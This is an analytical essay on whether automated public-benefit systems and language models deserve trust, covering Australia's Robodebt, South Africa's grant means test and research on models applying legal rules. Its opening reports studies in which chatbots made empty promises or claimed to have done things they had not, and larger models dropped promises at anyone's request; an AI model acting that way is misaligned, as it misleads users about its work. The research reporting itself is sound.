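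Researchers gave four small models and one frontier model 293 requests for some later action, such as a reminder or a call back. With no tools and no information about their own set-up, the small models failed in 45.9 per cent of responses, either making an empty promise or claiming to have done something they had not. The frontier model failed in 4.4 per cent, but it was also the judge and so graded its own answers. Over half of the requests came from hand-written templates. The figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often real users receive empty promises.

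Even when a suitable tool was available, every model made some promises without using it. Telling the models what they could and could not do nearly halved the small models' failures when no tool existed, but made no difference when a scheduling tool was available.

Suppose the agency's chatbot tells Dana that a colleague will ring her about her hospital stay. The agency controls whether that promise can be kept, because staff will only know to ring her if the agency has connected the chatbot to their task list.

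Normally, only the person who receives a promise can release the other party from it. In a simulated workplace, *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) found that smaller models kept promises even after that person had released them, while larger ones dropped promises when anyone told them to. Giving the models an explicit rule corrected this deference, so developers can probably train or instruct models to handle promises properly. A philosopher who judges trustworthiness by function might then say that the model has commitments. Ryan could reply that it still cannot answer for breaking one, and for now he seems right, because a chatbot can produce an apology but only the agency can compensate Dana.

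Work on interacting AI systems uses "commitment" in another sense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that a system can become more trustworthy by being credibly committed to erasing any private information it receives. Such a commitment works best when the system cannot do otherwise, whereas a person can still break a promise. If the system erases Dana's data, she has less to trust anyone with. But the paper also warns that binding commitments can prevent recourse when the stakes are high, and a suspension that no official can stop would be an example.

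### The authority as trustee

If software cannot owe Dana anything, the natural alternative is to trust the agency. Ryan takes this approach to the auction site eBay, saying that buyers rely on its payment process and recommendation algorithms but trust the company to protect them from fraud.

Hawley's doubts about trusting groups apply less strongly to public authorities, because the law places duties on the office itself. If every official who dealt with Dana's claim left, the agency would still owe her the money.

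Suppose, however, that the agency buys its scoring model from a company that keeps the code and training data secret. The agency believes the company's accuracy figures, wants to treat everyone fairly, and tells claimants that it uses the model. Harper and Weber argue that such a "black box" makes an institution less able to judge whether its own decisions are just, and the public less able to challenge them. They also argue that the Los Angeles Police Department failed in its fiduciary responsibility when it developed and used software to predict crime.

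Whether the agency can keep its promises depends on what they are. If it has promised to pay the right amount, its officials can check by recalculating a random sample of awards by hand. They can do this without the code, just as a doctor can prescribe a drug based on clinical trials without knowing exactly how it works. Durán and Pozzi discuss a similar view of AI called computational reliabilism, which holds that evidence of robustness, sound scientific practice and expert scrutiny can justify relying on a system that nobody can see into. They add that when few such indicators are available, each gains too much influence. An agency clearly has this problem if its only indicator is the seller's own accuracy figure.

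A promise to ignore irrelevant facts about claimants is harder to keep. Datta, Sen and Zick developed a technique that measures how much each input influences a model's output. They applied it to a 23-year-old man from Vietnam whom a model had classed as having a low income, although he had made US$14,000 in capital gains. Only 2.1 per cent of people with gains above US$10,000 had low incomes. The model had relied mostly on his marital status, relationship and education, more than on his ethnicity or country of origin.

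The agency could learn something similar about Dana's score without seeing the code if the contract allowed it to run altered copies of files through the model. If the contract forbids such tests, the agency cannot honestly assure her that being single did not count against her. An explanation tool from the seller would be of limited help because, as Durán and Pozzi point out, somebody has to check the explanations too, and a company could design them to suit its own interests.

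Tang and colleagues' test for chatbots applies rather well to the agency here. If the agency signs a contract that keeps the model secret and then promises on its website to explain every score, it has made a promise it cannot keep. Its officials may be entirely sincere, but the agency is not trustworthy about explanations. It could pay for the right to test the model. It could also promise less, for example by telling claimants that the score only selects files for review and that nobody at the agency can explain it. Promising less would be honest, though a court might find that the law requires more.

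Agencies have never been able to see their officials' thoughts, yet claimants managed to trust them, which is a fair argument against demanding full inspection of a model. But a manager can ask an official for his reasons, compare them with the file, and move him to other work if they are poor. The agency needs some comparable way to find out when the model is failing and to act on it. It also needs to know when the company changes the model, because a sample that officials checked before the change is weak evidence about the new version.

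### Software, user and regulator

The vendor case involves parties other than the agency. Lahusen and colleagues see separate problems of trustworthiness in the software, its use and its regulation, and say these problems may complement one another or even be incompatible.

Each party's trustworthiness depends partly on what the others do. A developer may have thoroughly tested a model for choosing which claims to review. If the agency later uses the same score to reject claims, the tests don't cover that use, although the code is unchanged. The regulator may know the model only from documents the developer gave the agency, and the developer may have trained the model on the agency's old audits. An error in those audits can then pass from the agency to the developer to the regulator without anyone checking it, even if all three act in good faith.

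Improving one party can also make another worse. A regulator that approves a fixed version of a system makes the software more predictable, but an agency that then discovers a fault may have to keep using the faulty version until the regulator approves the correction. A strict privacy rule may stop the agency from recording claimants' ethnic origin, which protects their data but makes it harder to find out whether the model disadvantages a minority. Officials who depart from the program's recommendation in hard cases may treat claimants more humanely but less consistently. An agency therefore cannot improve every quality on the three lists at once, though these conflicts are not a reason to give up on regulation, privacy or discretion.

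A further conflict arises because the state both uses these systems and makes the rules for them. Lahusen and colleagues warn that the more governments depend on the systems, the less room they may have to make rules that protect the public. For example, a government that has let its experienced caseworkers go will find it hard to order an agency to switch off the software, because too few people would be left to decide the claims.

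## From the purpose of a law to the target of a program

The agency owes Dana the support that the law provides, but officials and programmers must turn that law into fields, formulas and cut-offs before software can apply it. Several people choose these, often years apart, and most of them work from what the previous person handed over rather than from the statute.

### The chain of delegation

The table follows Dana's housing support from the statute to the official's screen.

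| Step | Who usually chooses | Dana's housing support | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislature | Help people on low incomes keep their homes | Cases nobody foresaw |
| Policy | Minister and agency | Pay according to monthly income; review doubtful claims | Exceptions the law allows |
| Target variable | Agency, vendor or developer | Whether an auditor would find an error | The difference between fraud and a slip |
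| Data | Developer, from records other bodies keep | Tax record, past addresses, old audits | Whatever nobody recorded, such as a fifth payday |
| Threshold | Manager or minister | A score of 0.30 | How close a case was to the line |

Parliament has to delegate some decisions because it can't write rules for every kind of payslip. Its members have the authority to decide whom the support should help, but few of them have ever seen a tax file. They rely on a developer who knows the file well but has no mandate to decide who deserves help. Yet when she makes "an auditor found an error" the target variable, she groups claimants who hid a second job with those who mistyped a date, and with cases where a clerk entered the wrong rent. The model then predicts whether an auditor would find any of these errors, even if the legislature wanted the agency to catch only fraud.

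Choices further down the chain are also harder to challenge. Governments publish statutes and regulations, and lawyers can challenge them in court. Agencies seldom publish target variables, and vendors may treat them as trade secrets. An agency that buys a finished product may even adjust its policy to fit a target variable that the vendor chose for an earlier customer.

### Proxies and construct validity

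No agency can see directly whether someone is poor, honest or able to work, so it uses a proxy that it can record. Officials relied on proxies long before computers. A birth certificate is an almost perfect proxy for age. A payslip is a good proxy for earnings, though it misses cash jobs.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. An accurate figure can still have low construct validity. A bank can report to the cent how much money entered an account, but that total is a poor measure of income if half of it was a loan.

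Dana's agency could test its own income figure by drawing 500 claims at random and comparing the figure with the claimants' payslips. It would also need to check who the errors affect. A figure that is right on average, or for most workers, may be badly wrong for people with irregular shifts, who are more likely than others to need housing support. A vendor who tested the figure on the whole working population could truthfully report good results, but the agency would learn little from them about the figure's accuracy for its claimants.

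Validity also depends on what the agency does with the measure. A gap between what Dana declared and what her tax record shows is a sensible reason to ask her about it, but it doesn't establish that she owes money. Australia's government ignored this distinction for more than three years.

### Robodebt

Centrelink, which pays Australia's welfare benefits, has to calculate most of them for each fortnight from the recipient's earnings in that fortnight. The tax office holds annual earnings figures from employers. For years the government had compared the two sets of records to find people who might have declared too little. The comparison produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, but officials had enough staff to investigate only about 20,000 of them, starting with the highest risks.

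In its 2015 budget the government planned to pursue far more of these cases and expected to recover A$1.5 billion. From July 2016 an automated system replaced most of the officials' work. It sent letters to people whose records showed a discrepancy, asking them to explain it on a website. If they did not enter their earnings, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights, recalculated the benefit and issued a debt notice. By one estimate it could issue 20,000 notices a week, as many as the cases officials had investigated in a year. Journalists soon called it Robodebt.

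An invented example shows what averaging does. A man earns 26,000 dollars in 13 fortnights, at 2,000 dollars each, and then loses his job. For the next 13 fortnights he earns nothing and receives a benefit of 500 dollars. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above 300. He has no earnings in those fortnights, so he is entitled to the full 500 and owes nothing. The software reaches a different result:

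1. It divides 26,000 by 26 and gets earnings of 1,000 dollars a fortnight.
2. It subtracts 300, which leaves 700 dollars above the limit.
3. It takes half of that, 350 dollars, off the benefit, so his entitlement appears to be 150 dollars.
4. It multiplies the 350 dollars by the 13 fortnights on benefit and issues a debt of 4,550 dollars.

The arithmetic is correct, but the software always assumed that earnings were spread evenly across the year, so it wrongly counted 1,000 dollars of income in fortnights when he earned nothing. His entitlement depends on his actual earnings in each fortnight, and nobody can recover those from an annual total, because many patterns of work add up to 26,000 dollars.

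Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Suppose a woman is on the same benefit all year and earns 600 dollars every second fortnight. Her benefit should fall by 150 dollars in each of those 13 fortnights, or 1,950 dollars over the year. But her earnings average 300 dollars a fortnight, so the formula would take off nothing. The method is exact for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It is least suited to people who worked for part of the year and claimed for the rest, and there will always be many of them on an unemployment benefit.

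#### Who had to prove what

Under the old procedure, an official looked into a discrepancy and decided whether there was a debt. Robodebt made recipients prove that they owed nothing. Some alleged debts dated from before the period for which the tax office asks people to keep records. The notices did not explain how the software had calculated the amount, and some people had to start paying while they were still contesting the debt.

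A Senate inquiry that began in 2017 concluded that the department had a fundamental conflict of interest, because it recouped more money when people found it harder to prove their income. The department gained from its own errors and so had little reason to look for them, which is a serious defect in a measuring system. The mothers of two young men who died by suicide after receiving notices wrote to a later inquiry, and a senator read their letters aloud.

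The government had repeated warnings. Before the scheme started, lawyers had advised that it did not comply with the legislation. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, recommended that the department tell people about the averaging and evaluate the scheme before expanding it. A year later the government extended it instead. At the Royal Commission that examined the scheme from 2022, a lawyer from the Department of Social Services agreed with the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, that officials left unfavourable legal advice in draft.

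Holmes reported in July 2023 that officials had devised Robodebt "without regard to the social security law". She found that public servants at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, knew it would involve averaging and misled Cabinet by leaving this out. Ministers therefore approved the budget measure without knowing which proxy it used.

#### Settlements and findings against officials

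In November 2019, the government agreed to Federal Court orders that debts calculated by averaging were unlawful. In May 2020, it announced that it would scrap Robodebt and repay 470,000 debts. Some people had more than one debt, and the minister Bill Shorten later put the number of people affected at 433,000, according to TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients*.

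In June 2021 the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action. Much of the settlement's A$1.872 billion value was money the government should never have demanded, since it includes A$751 million in repayments and the cancellation of all remaining debts. Justice Bernard Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". After the Royal Commission uncovered more misconduct, the lawyers for the class reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

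Robodebt failed even as a way of raising money. By September 2019 the government had spent A$606 million on it and recouped A$785 million, a surplus of A$179 million. The refunds alone came to about four times that surplus.

The Public Service Commission finished its own inquiry in 2024 with several fines and demotions but no dismissals. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its findings on six people whom Holmes had referred to it. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the submission to Cabinet. ACS's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* gives his position at the time as general manager of business integrity at the Department of Human Services. Serena Wilson,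 a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either of them for prosecution because key admissions would not be admissible in a criminal court.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister. Holmes had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled. Ky Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared* reports that the Commission attributed his failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The two findings can be reconciled, because the Commission considered only whether six people had been corrupt in specific events, and a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt.

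Withnell's deception affected the step between statute and policy, where the department responsible for the law might have stopped the plan. Wilson's deception affected the outside check that might have stopped it two years later, and neither deception involved the code.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa's government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for working-age adults with no other means. The grant now pays R370 (about US$23) a month. The constitution gives people who cannot support themselves and their dependants a right to appropriate social assistance. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court judge Twala (2025) set out how lawmakers and officials turned that right into a test that software can run.

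The Social Assistance Act leaves the conditions for this grant to regulations, which the social development minister makes with the finance minister's agreement. The regulations require applicants to have "insufficient means", defined as receiving no income or financial support, and set the income threshold at R624 a month. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), which pays the grant, may check this with what the regulations call "a proxy means test", which involves searching government databases and checking with the applicant's bank. In practice, the agency counted the money that came into the account that month.

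Whether people can support themselves depends on their debts, their dependants and whether last month's money will come again, none of which deposits show. Two lawyers from the Centre for Applied Legal Studies, which represented a friend of the court in the case, give the example in Daily Maverick of an unemployed man who collects money from relatives for his aunt's funeral. A week later the money is gone, and SASSA's software rejects his application because his account received funds. A loan can have the same effect. Someone who borrows R700 to repair a roof goes over the threshold and loses the R370, but still has to repay the loan.

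#### What changed in 2022

In April 2022 the minister moved the grant from disaster law to ordinary welfare law. The new regulations allowed only online applications, cut the threshold from R595 to R350, and gave the bank check priority when it conflicted with the databases. Between March and April, applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. These figures are undisputed, but they don't isolate the effect of the bank check, because the government changed several rules at once.

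Black Sash, a civil society organisation, then went to court over the lower threshold, and a settlement raised it to R624, which was then the food poverty line. By the time of Twala's judgment, the poverty line had risen but the threshold had not, so the figure in the regulations no longer matched the food poverty line as it had when the parties agreed on it.

Some evidence exists on how often the checks went wrong, mostly from the side that brought the case. The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants cited university researchers who estimated in October 2021 that SASSA was wrongly rejecting about 35 per cent of eligible applicants. That estimate concerns outdated databases. The unemployment data were one to two years old, and many people had lost jobs since. The researchers also made the estimate before the bank check took priority. Roberts (2026),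 in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that at the appeal hearing in 2026 the two organisations put the databases' error rate at 33 per cent and said that 99 per cent of appeals failed. The appeals figure is weak evidence of whether the original decisions were right, because the regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal. The man with the funeral money could not have explained it there either.

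#### The ruling and the appeal

On 23 January 2025 Twala ruled that "income" means money a person receives regularly for work or from investments, and that "financial support" means regular support from the state or from somebody with a duty to provide it. One-off gifts and money held for others count as neither. He agreed with the government that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud and waste. But he held that the government's reading of the two terms was unlawful because it excluded deserving people and was intended to do so in order to save money.

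*Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), a Wits University article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, reports that the court struck down the rules authorising the automated bank and database checks. The court also required the agency to accept new evidence on appeal, according to *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025), a summary by the law firm Fasken.

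The National Treasury had defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of means available. Without it, the Treasury argued, the state would end up paying practically everyone who applied, and the applicants' definition of income could add up to R60 billion a year to the cost. The campaigners give this defence too little credit, because many poor South Africans work informally and have no payslips, so SASSA had few other records to use. But the lack of records only justifies using deposits as a reason to ask questions, as Australia's officials had used discrepancies before 2016, and not as proof of income. The Treasury also relied on appeals to correct mistakes, but the government's lawyers conceded in court that the appeal procedure was too narrow.

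The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Counsel for SASSA pointed to free call centres and to kiosks where staff help people apply, according to SABC News' *SASSA tells court measures are in place to improve SRD grant access* (2026). This addresses part of the complaint about online-only applications, but kiosk staff cannot change how the software treats a bank deposit.

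The judges reserved their decision and had still not given it on 25 November 2026, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government is meanwhile holding back its plan for permanent income support, because officials designed the plan with this grant's rules in mind.

### Program, purpose or institution

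The fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme was the proxy it used, which officials kept after lawyers had told them it was unlawful. The scheme's purpose was sound, since recovering money that people were not entitled to is an ordinary task for a benefit agency. The code did its arithmetic correctly, so better software would not have prevented the failure. Robodebt was mainly a failure of the institution, and honest advice to Cabinet in 2015 would probably have prevented it.

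The South African case is harder to judge because the parties disagree about what the system was for. Kelle Howson, a researcher at the Institute for Economic Justice, argues in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) that the Treasury fixed the budget before anyone estimated how many people were in need, and that the barriers were added afterwards to keep numbers down. The Treasury told the court that the online process served only to keep out fraud and people who did not qualify. If Howson and Twala are right, the software did what its designers wanted by fitting the budget, but it conflicted with the constitution. Whether it was aligned would then depend on whose purpose counts, and for a public authority the constitution has to come first.

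Software errors may also have contributed. The organisations that brought the case alleged that the bank check sometimes registered income when no money had arrived, and that it counted transfers within a household twice. A better program could correct both errors, but it still could not determine whether a deposit was a loan. That weakness remains whatever the appeal judges decide about the government's motives.

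A sceptic would be mostly right to object that these are cases of bad government, not AI misalignment. Robodebt used simple division, and the South African test compares a month's deposits with an amount set in a regulation. Neither system learned anything or had a goal of its own, and research on making advanced AI safe would not have helped the people affected. Calling these cases failures of AI might even help the people responsible by letting them blame a machine. Gaffley's article draws lessons about AI from the South African case, but only by analogy.

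Bad government can itself cause misalignment, although the objection treats the two as competing explanations. Officials specify the law's purposes for the software, and when they do so badly or dishonestly, the system is misaligned, however simple its code. Automation also contributed to the harm. Without it, at about 20,000 investigations a year, a bad rule would have reached far fewer people, and some of the officials applying it would have seen the problem. One employee, Colleen Taylor, did see it and tried to raise concerns inside the department in 2017, but by then the department no longer needed people like her to issue the notices.

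Building a learned system involves the same chain of choices, but fewer of them are visible. Suppose Centrelink had trained a model on several years of Robodebt debts. The model would have learned to flag people who worked for part of the year, because those were the people with debts on file, even though none of its code divided annual income by 26. Dutch authorities used a learned risk model of this kind on childcare benefits. A legal aid lawyer could expose Robodebt's averaging with a client's payslips and a calculator. To challenge the trained model, she would need the training data, an expert and probably a court order, and the department could still reply that the model's predictions closely matched its records.

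## Why trustworthiness cannot be reduced to a list of requirements

After a failure like Robodebt, a government can write requirements that would have prevented it. For instance, an agency must not work out fortnightly earnings from an annual figure, and it must have final legal advice before it launches a scheme. If the list were long enough, perhaps any authority that met every item would deserve trust. The argument against this idea has four premises:

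1. A specification names a finite number of conditions that someone can check.
2. A trustworthy authority also responds well to cases that nobody foresaw when writing the conditions.
3. Parties that lack trustworthiness can imitate its signs, and they have more reason to do so once somebody rewards the signs.
4. Different groups have different good reasons to trust or distrust the same system.
5. So an authority can meet every condition in a specification and still not deserve the trust of everyone who depends on it.

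No list of requirements is sufficient for trustworthiness, but a list can include necessary ones. For example, it can require correct calculations, and an agency that cannot calculate correctly is untrustworthy however kind its staff are.

The first premise holds if "check" means "check in advance". The difficulty lies in checking conditions, not in their finite number, since a single condition can cover any number of cases. "Pay a pension to everyone over 65" is one such condition, and an agency could just as easily adopt "respond well to every case". But suppose an inspector runs 1,000 test claims through a program and finds no bad responses. He can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent, because a program with that rate would pass 1,000 claims in a row only about one time in twenty. At 10,000 claims a month, a rate just under that limit still means almost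 30 bad responses a month. He has also learned nothing about kinds of claim that were missing from his sample.

### A missed deadline

Dana has to confirm her income by 1 March. On 26 February an ambulance takes her to hospital with a burst appendix, and she goes home on 4 March.

Dana misses a deadline while she is in hospital, and a rules program compares two dates and suspends her payment. Programmers could add an exception for anyone who was in hospital on the day of the deadline and sends in a discharge letter within two weeks. That would help Dana, but not a father who spent the same week at his daughter's hospital bed, or a woman who went home the day before the deadline, dizzy from painkillers. It would also help a man who forgot the deadline but had a knee scan at the hospital that afternoon. Requiring an overnight stay would exclude him, but it would also exclude someone who spent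 fourteen hours in an emergency department and was then sent home.

Suppose the agency instead uses a model trained on past late confirmations to predict whether a claimant is still entitled to the money, and keeps paying anyone who scores above 0.80. Dana has never been late before, so she scores 0.91 and keeps her payment. This is the right result, but her illness played no part in it, because the data has no field for illness. The patient in the next bed, who also claims housing support, has moved three times and missed one earlier deadline, so she scores 0.62 and loses her payment. The agency could fairly say that the score addresses what it most needs to know, whether the money is still due, and that it suspends fewer people than the date rule. But it treats two people with the same excuse differently because of facts unrelated to that excuse.

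An official who reads Dana's discharge letter can lift the suspension in five minutes. He would probably do the same for the father, although no rule mentions fathers. His colleague at the next desk might refuse both, reasoning that people can still phone from a hospital.

Even a plain deadline can be hard to apply from written records. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) examines a Canadian bill that bars refugee claims made after one year. Researchers used language models to sort court decisions by whether the claim was late. In a benchmark of 600 decisions, 45 were not refugee reviews. Of the other 555, 337 concerned timely claims and 46 concerned late ones. The timing was unclear in 172, almost a third of the 555. Judges may have had no reason to mention the dates, but a program that works from documents can use only what the documents contain.

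### Open texture and discretion

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why exceptions like the one for hospital patients never cover every case. His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, and studying the word "vehicle" will not settle the matter. Hart called this feature of general rules open texture. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not fully decided what they want until such a case arises and someone must weigh quiet in the park against the children's fun. Likewise, once the programmers have thought of the father, they still have to decide whether the agency should forgive people who could have confirmed on time but had something more important on their minds.

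In public agencies, the officials who met the public used to make most of these decisions. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats and argued in 1980 that their decisions and routines effectively become the policy. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computerization shifted this power away from such officials in two Dutch agencies.

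Officials who awarded student grants once knew many of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. If a shopkeeper had no proper accounts, the officials estimated his income. By the early 1980s, they mostly accepted or rejected what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected. Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the system introduced that year, cameras recorded the offence and a computer sent a fixed fine. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

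Bovens and Zouridis argue that discretion passed to system designers, because they decide how to define vague terms and turn laws into decision trees. These decisions can also be legally wrong, as when an administrative court rejected the student-grant system's interpretation of the rules on travel expenses. A designer also has to decide for a whole category of people before meeting any of them, so nobody like the father can make her reconsider.

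Under the old arrangement, officials' prejudices could affect their decisions. Officials gave one girl a smaller grant than a boy would have got because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department turned down a student he had seen arriving by car. Bovens and Zouridis credit the new systems with removing this kind of prejudice and applying the law almost perfectly. They worry about the systems' rigidity, which they consider arbitrary in its own way because it ignores a person's circumstances.

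### Inconsistent officials

Human discretion can be extremely inconsistent. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami's immigration court had a 5 per cent chance of success with one judge and an 88 per cent chance with another. Differences between the cases can hardly explain a gap that wide. Someone facing deportation might well prefer a rigid rule to a decision that depends so heavily on which judge hears the case.

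*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares the sentences that 123 retired judges and three language models gave in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less. Each model also stayed closer to the judges' average than the judges did, which the researchers take as a sign of greater accuracy. That conclusion is too strong, because a program that always output the judges' average would score perfectly on this measure without using any information from the case file.

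Consistency is valuable, but how much it helps depends on the rule. Suppose that 1,000 claimants a year miss a deadline because they are in hospital, and that all of them deserve to keep their money. The strictest officials accept 40 per cent of these excuses and the most lenient accept 95 per cent. If officials accept 70 per cent overall, they wrongly refuse 300 people. A rule that considers only the date is perfectly consistent, but it refuses all 1,000. A rule with a well-drafted exception for hospital stays might refuse only 100, which would clearly be better than the officials' results.

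The objection is therefore strong against anyone who wants to leave common cases to discretion, and a court in which everything depends on the judge is not trustworthy either. But the objection does not refute the second premise, which concerns what a trustworthy authority does, not what officials usually do.

### Incomplete contracts

A better reply, from economists and lawyers, is that people rely on incomplete instructions all the time. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the instructions that developers give an AI system with a contract. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Nobody can write one, because people cannot think of everything, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some facts. Even an agreement that looks complete, such as one to deliver 100 pounds of peas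 next Tuesday, leaves out exceptions that the parties intended, such as a hurricane destroying the crop.

Contracts still work because courts and social norms fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a robot that earns points for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward does not account for vases. A human worker's contract does not mention vases either, but it has an implied term about them, so she walks around the vase. She knows she might have to pay for it or lose her job, and she would feel ashamed of breaking it.

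People sometimes leave a term open deliberately because they expect a third party to have better information later. A legislature does this when it allows late confirmation for "good cause", which leaves the father's case to someone who will know his circumstances.

It is largely true that an incomplete list of requirements is harmless as long as the agency operates among courts, ombudsmen and decent officials, but the agency's trustworthiness then comes partly from institutions outside the list. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think writing all the relevant norms into the system is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms depend so much on context. In their example, a robot carrying boxes should normally avoid knocking over a vase, but nobody would care about the vase if the boxes contained medical equipment that trauma patients urgently needed.

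The comparison also fits public authorities imperfectly. A worker who takes a job carrying boxes has agreed to the terms and can quit, but Dana never agreed to the agency's terms and cannot leave. The worker also avoids breaking the vase because she anticipates what a court or her employer would say. The software does not work this way, so a court can only repair the damage afterwards, possibly long after Dana's landlord has stopped waiting for the rent. Gap-filling works for Dana only if someone at the agency can act before the rent is due.

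### Language models and legal standards

A language model might fill that role, since it can read both Dana's discharge letter and the words "good cause". An agency may then no longer have to convert the standard into fields and dates. Several recent experiments tested how well models apply such rules and standards.

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes and Almeida, 2025) reports five experiments in which models applied rules, including in cases where a rule's text conflicts with its purpose. Nunes and Almeida collected new judgments from 115 people and used both published cases and matching new ones, which they wrote after the models' training had ended so that the models could not have memorised them. The models' answers closely tracked the human ones in both sets. This is good evidence that models can recognise what a rule is for.

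Weighing a rule against fairness seems to be harder for language models. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment, varying whether the defendant appeared sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, while the human judges were swayed somewhat by sympathy. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on an April 2026 lecture by Posner, models also applied the rules on which jurisdiction's law governs a case without error, whereas human judges disagreed and sometimes made mistakes. Posner thinks this strength may also be a weakness, noting that law students apply the law just as rigidly and asking his audience whether they would want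 law students as judges.

The largest of these studies, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), compared three models with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the law against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference, but the models became somewhat less rigid when prompts drew attention to sympathy for a litigant or asked them to predict what a judge would decide. Katz describes a related result about contracts on his research page, *AI and the Law*. When the other party faced real hardship, people sometimes waived their rights or even shared the loss, but GPT-4o almost never shared the loss.

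These results can be reconciled with those of Nunes and Almeida. Recognising that a ban on vehicles isn't meant to cover an electric toy car requires interpreting the rule, while forgiving someone whom the rule plainly covers requires setting it aside. Models may be good at interpreting rules but poor at setting them aside. They may also have improved, since Katz and Zamir's study only includes models from 2025 or earlier. But sensitivity to instructions matters for an agency whichever model it uses. If the instructions "follow the law" and "do justice" produce opposite decisions, whoever writes the prompt has taken over the discretion that Bovens and Zouridis found among system designers.

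#### Knowing when a fact is missing

Officials who apply a standard such as "good cause" must also notice when they do not yet know enough. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this with unemployment claims in Colorado. The state's labour department gave them access to its training materials for adjudicators. In one example, a worker resigns after her employer cuts her pay from 35 to 25 dollars an hour. She may be eligible if the cut was "unreasonable" and she objected to it. Under the department's guidance, adjudicators should consider, among other things, whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only hers.

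The study gave four leading AI platforms the relevant statutes and official guidance, and tested them on cases that were clearly eligible, clearly ineligible, or missing a necessary fact. When a fact was missing, the platforms correctly withheld a decision only 15 per cent of the time on average, and otherwise approved or refused the claim. More elaborate prompts made them too cautious, and they also failed to decide clear cases.

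The researchers' own method works like a checklist. It draws the legal requirements from the guidance and the facts from the claim, then lists every requirement the facts do not adequately support. The system decides the claim if the list is empty and otherwise reports what is missing. The method raised accuracy across all cases to 89 per cent. If Dana wrote that she had been ill, such a system would probably ask for the dates of her stay, as a sensible official would.

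This result makes language models more promising for this work than the earlier results suggest. But the researchers created the incomplete cases by omitting facts that the guidance already called for. The method finds gaps that the writers of the guidance foresaw, but the study does not test how it would handle an excuse they had not imagined. Writing a full checklist is also hard. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that on questions about unemployment law across American states, all the leading models tested scored below 70 per cent on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong answers and missed ones. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites a finding by Kennan and colleagues that when agencies used models to turn food-aid and Medicaid policy into code, the result was accurate but incomplete.

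#### Judgement without a rule

Models do worse where no rule determines the answer. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used real records of homeless households in St. Louis from 2021 to 2024. They asked several models which of two households should have priority for longer-term housing, repeated this for many pairs, and combined the answers into a ranking. The rankings varied between runs and between models. They also differed from the official vulnerability scores and predicted caseworkers' decisions less accurately than those scores did.

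Disagreement with the official scores may not be a fault, since those scores have also been criticised and did not predict caseworkers' decisions very well either. But a model that ranks the same family high one day and low the next is no more consistent than Miami's immigration court. Earlier work by members of the same team found that caseworkers who used their discretion sometimes favoured less vulnerable households, and that these households gained more from intensive help, which suggests that the caseworkers knew something the scores did not measure.

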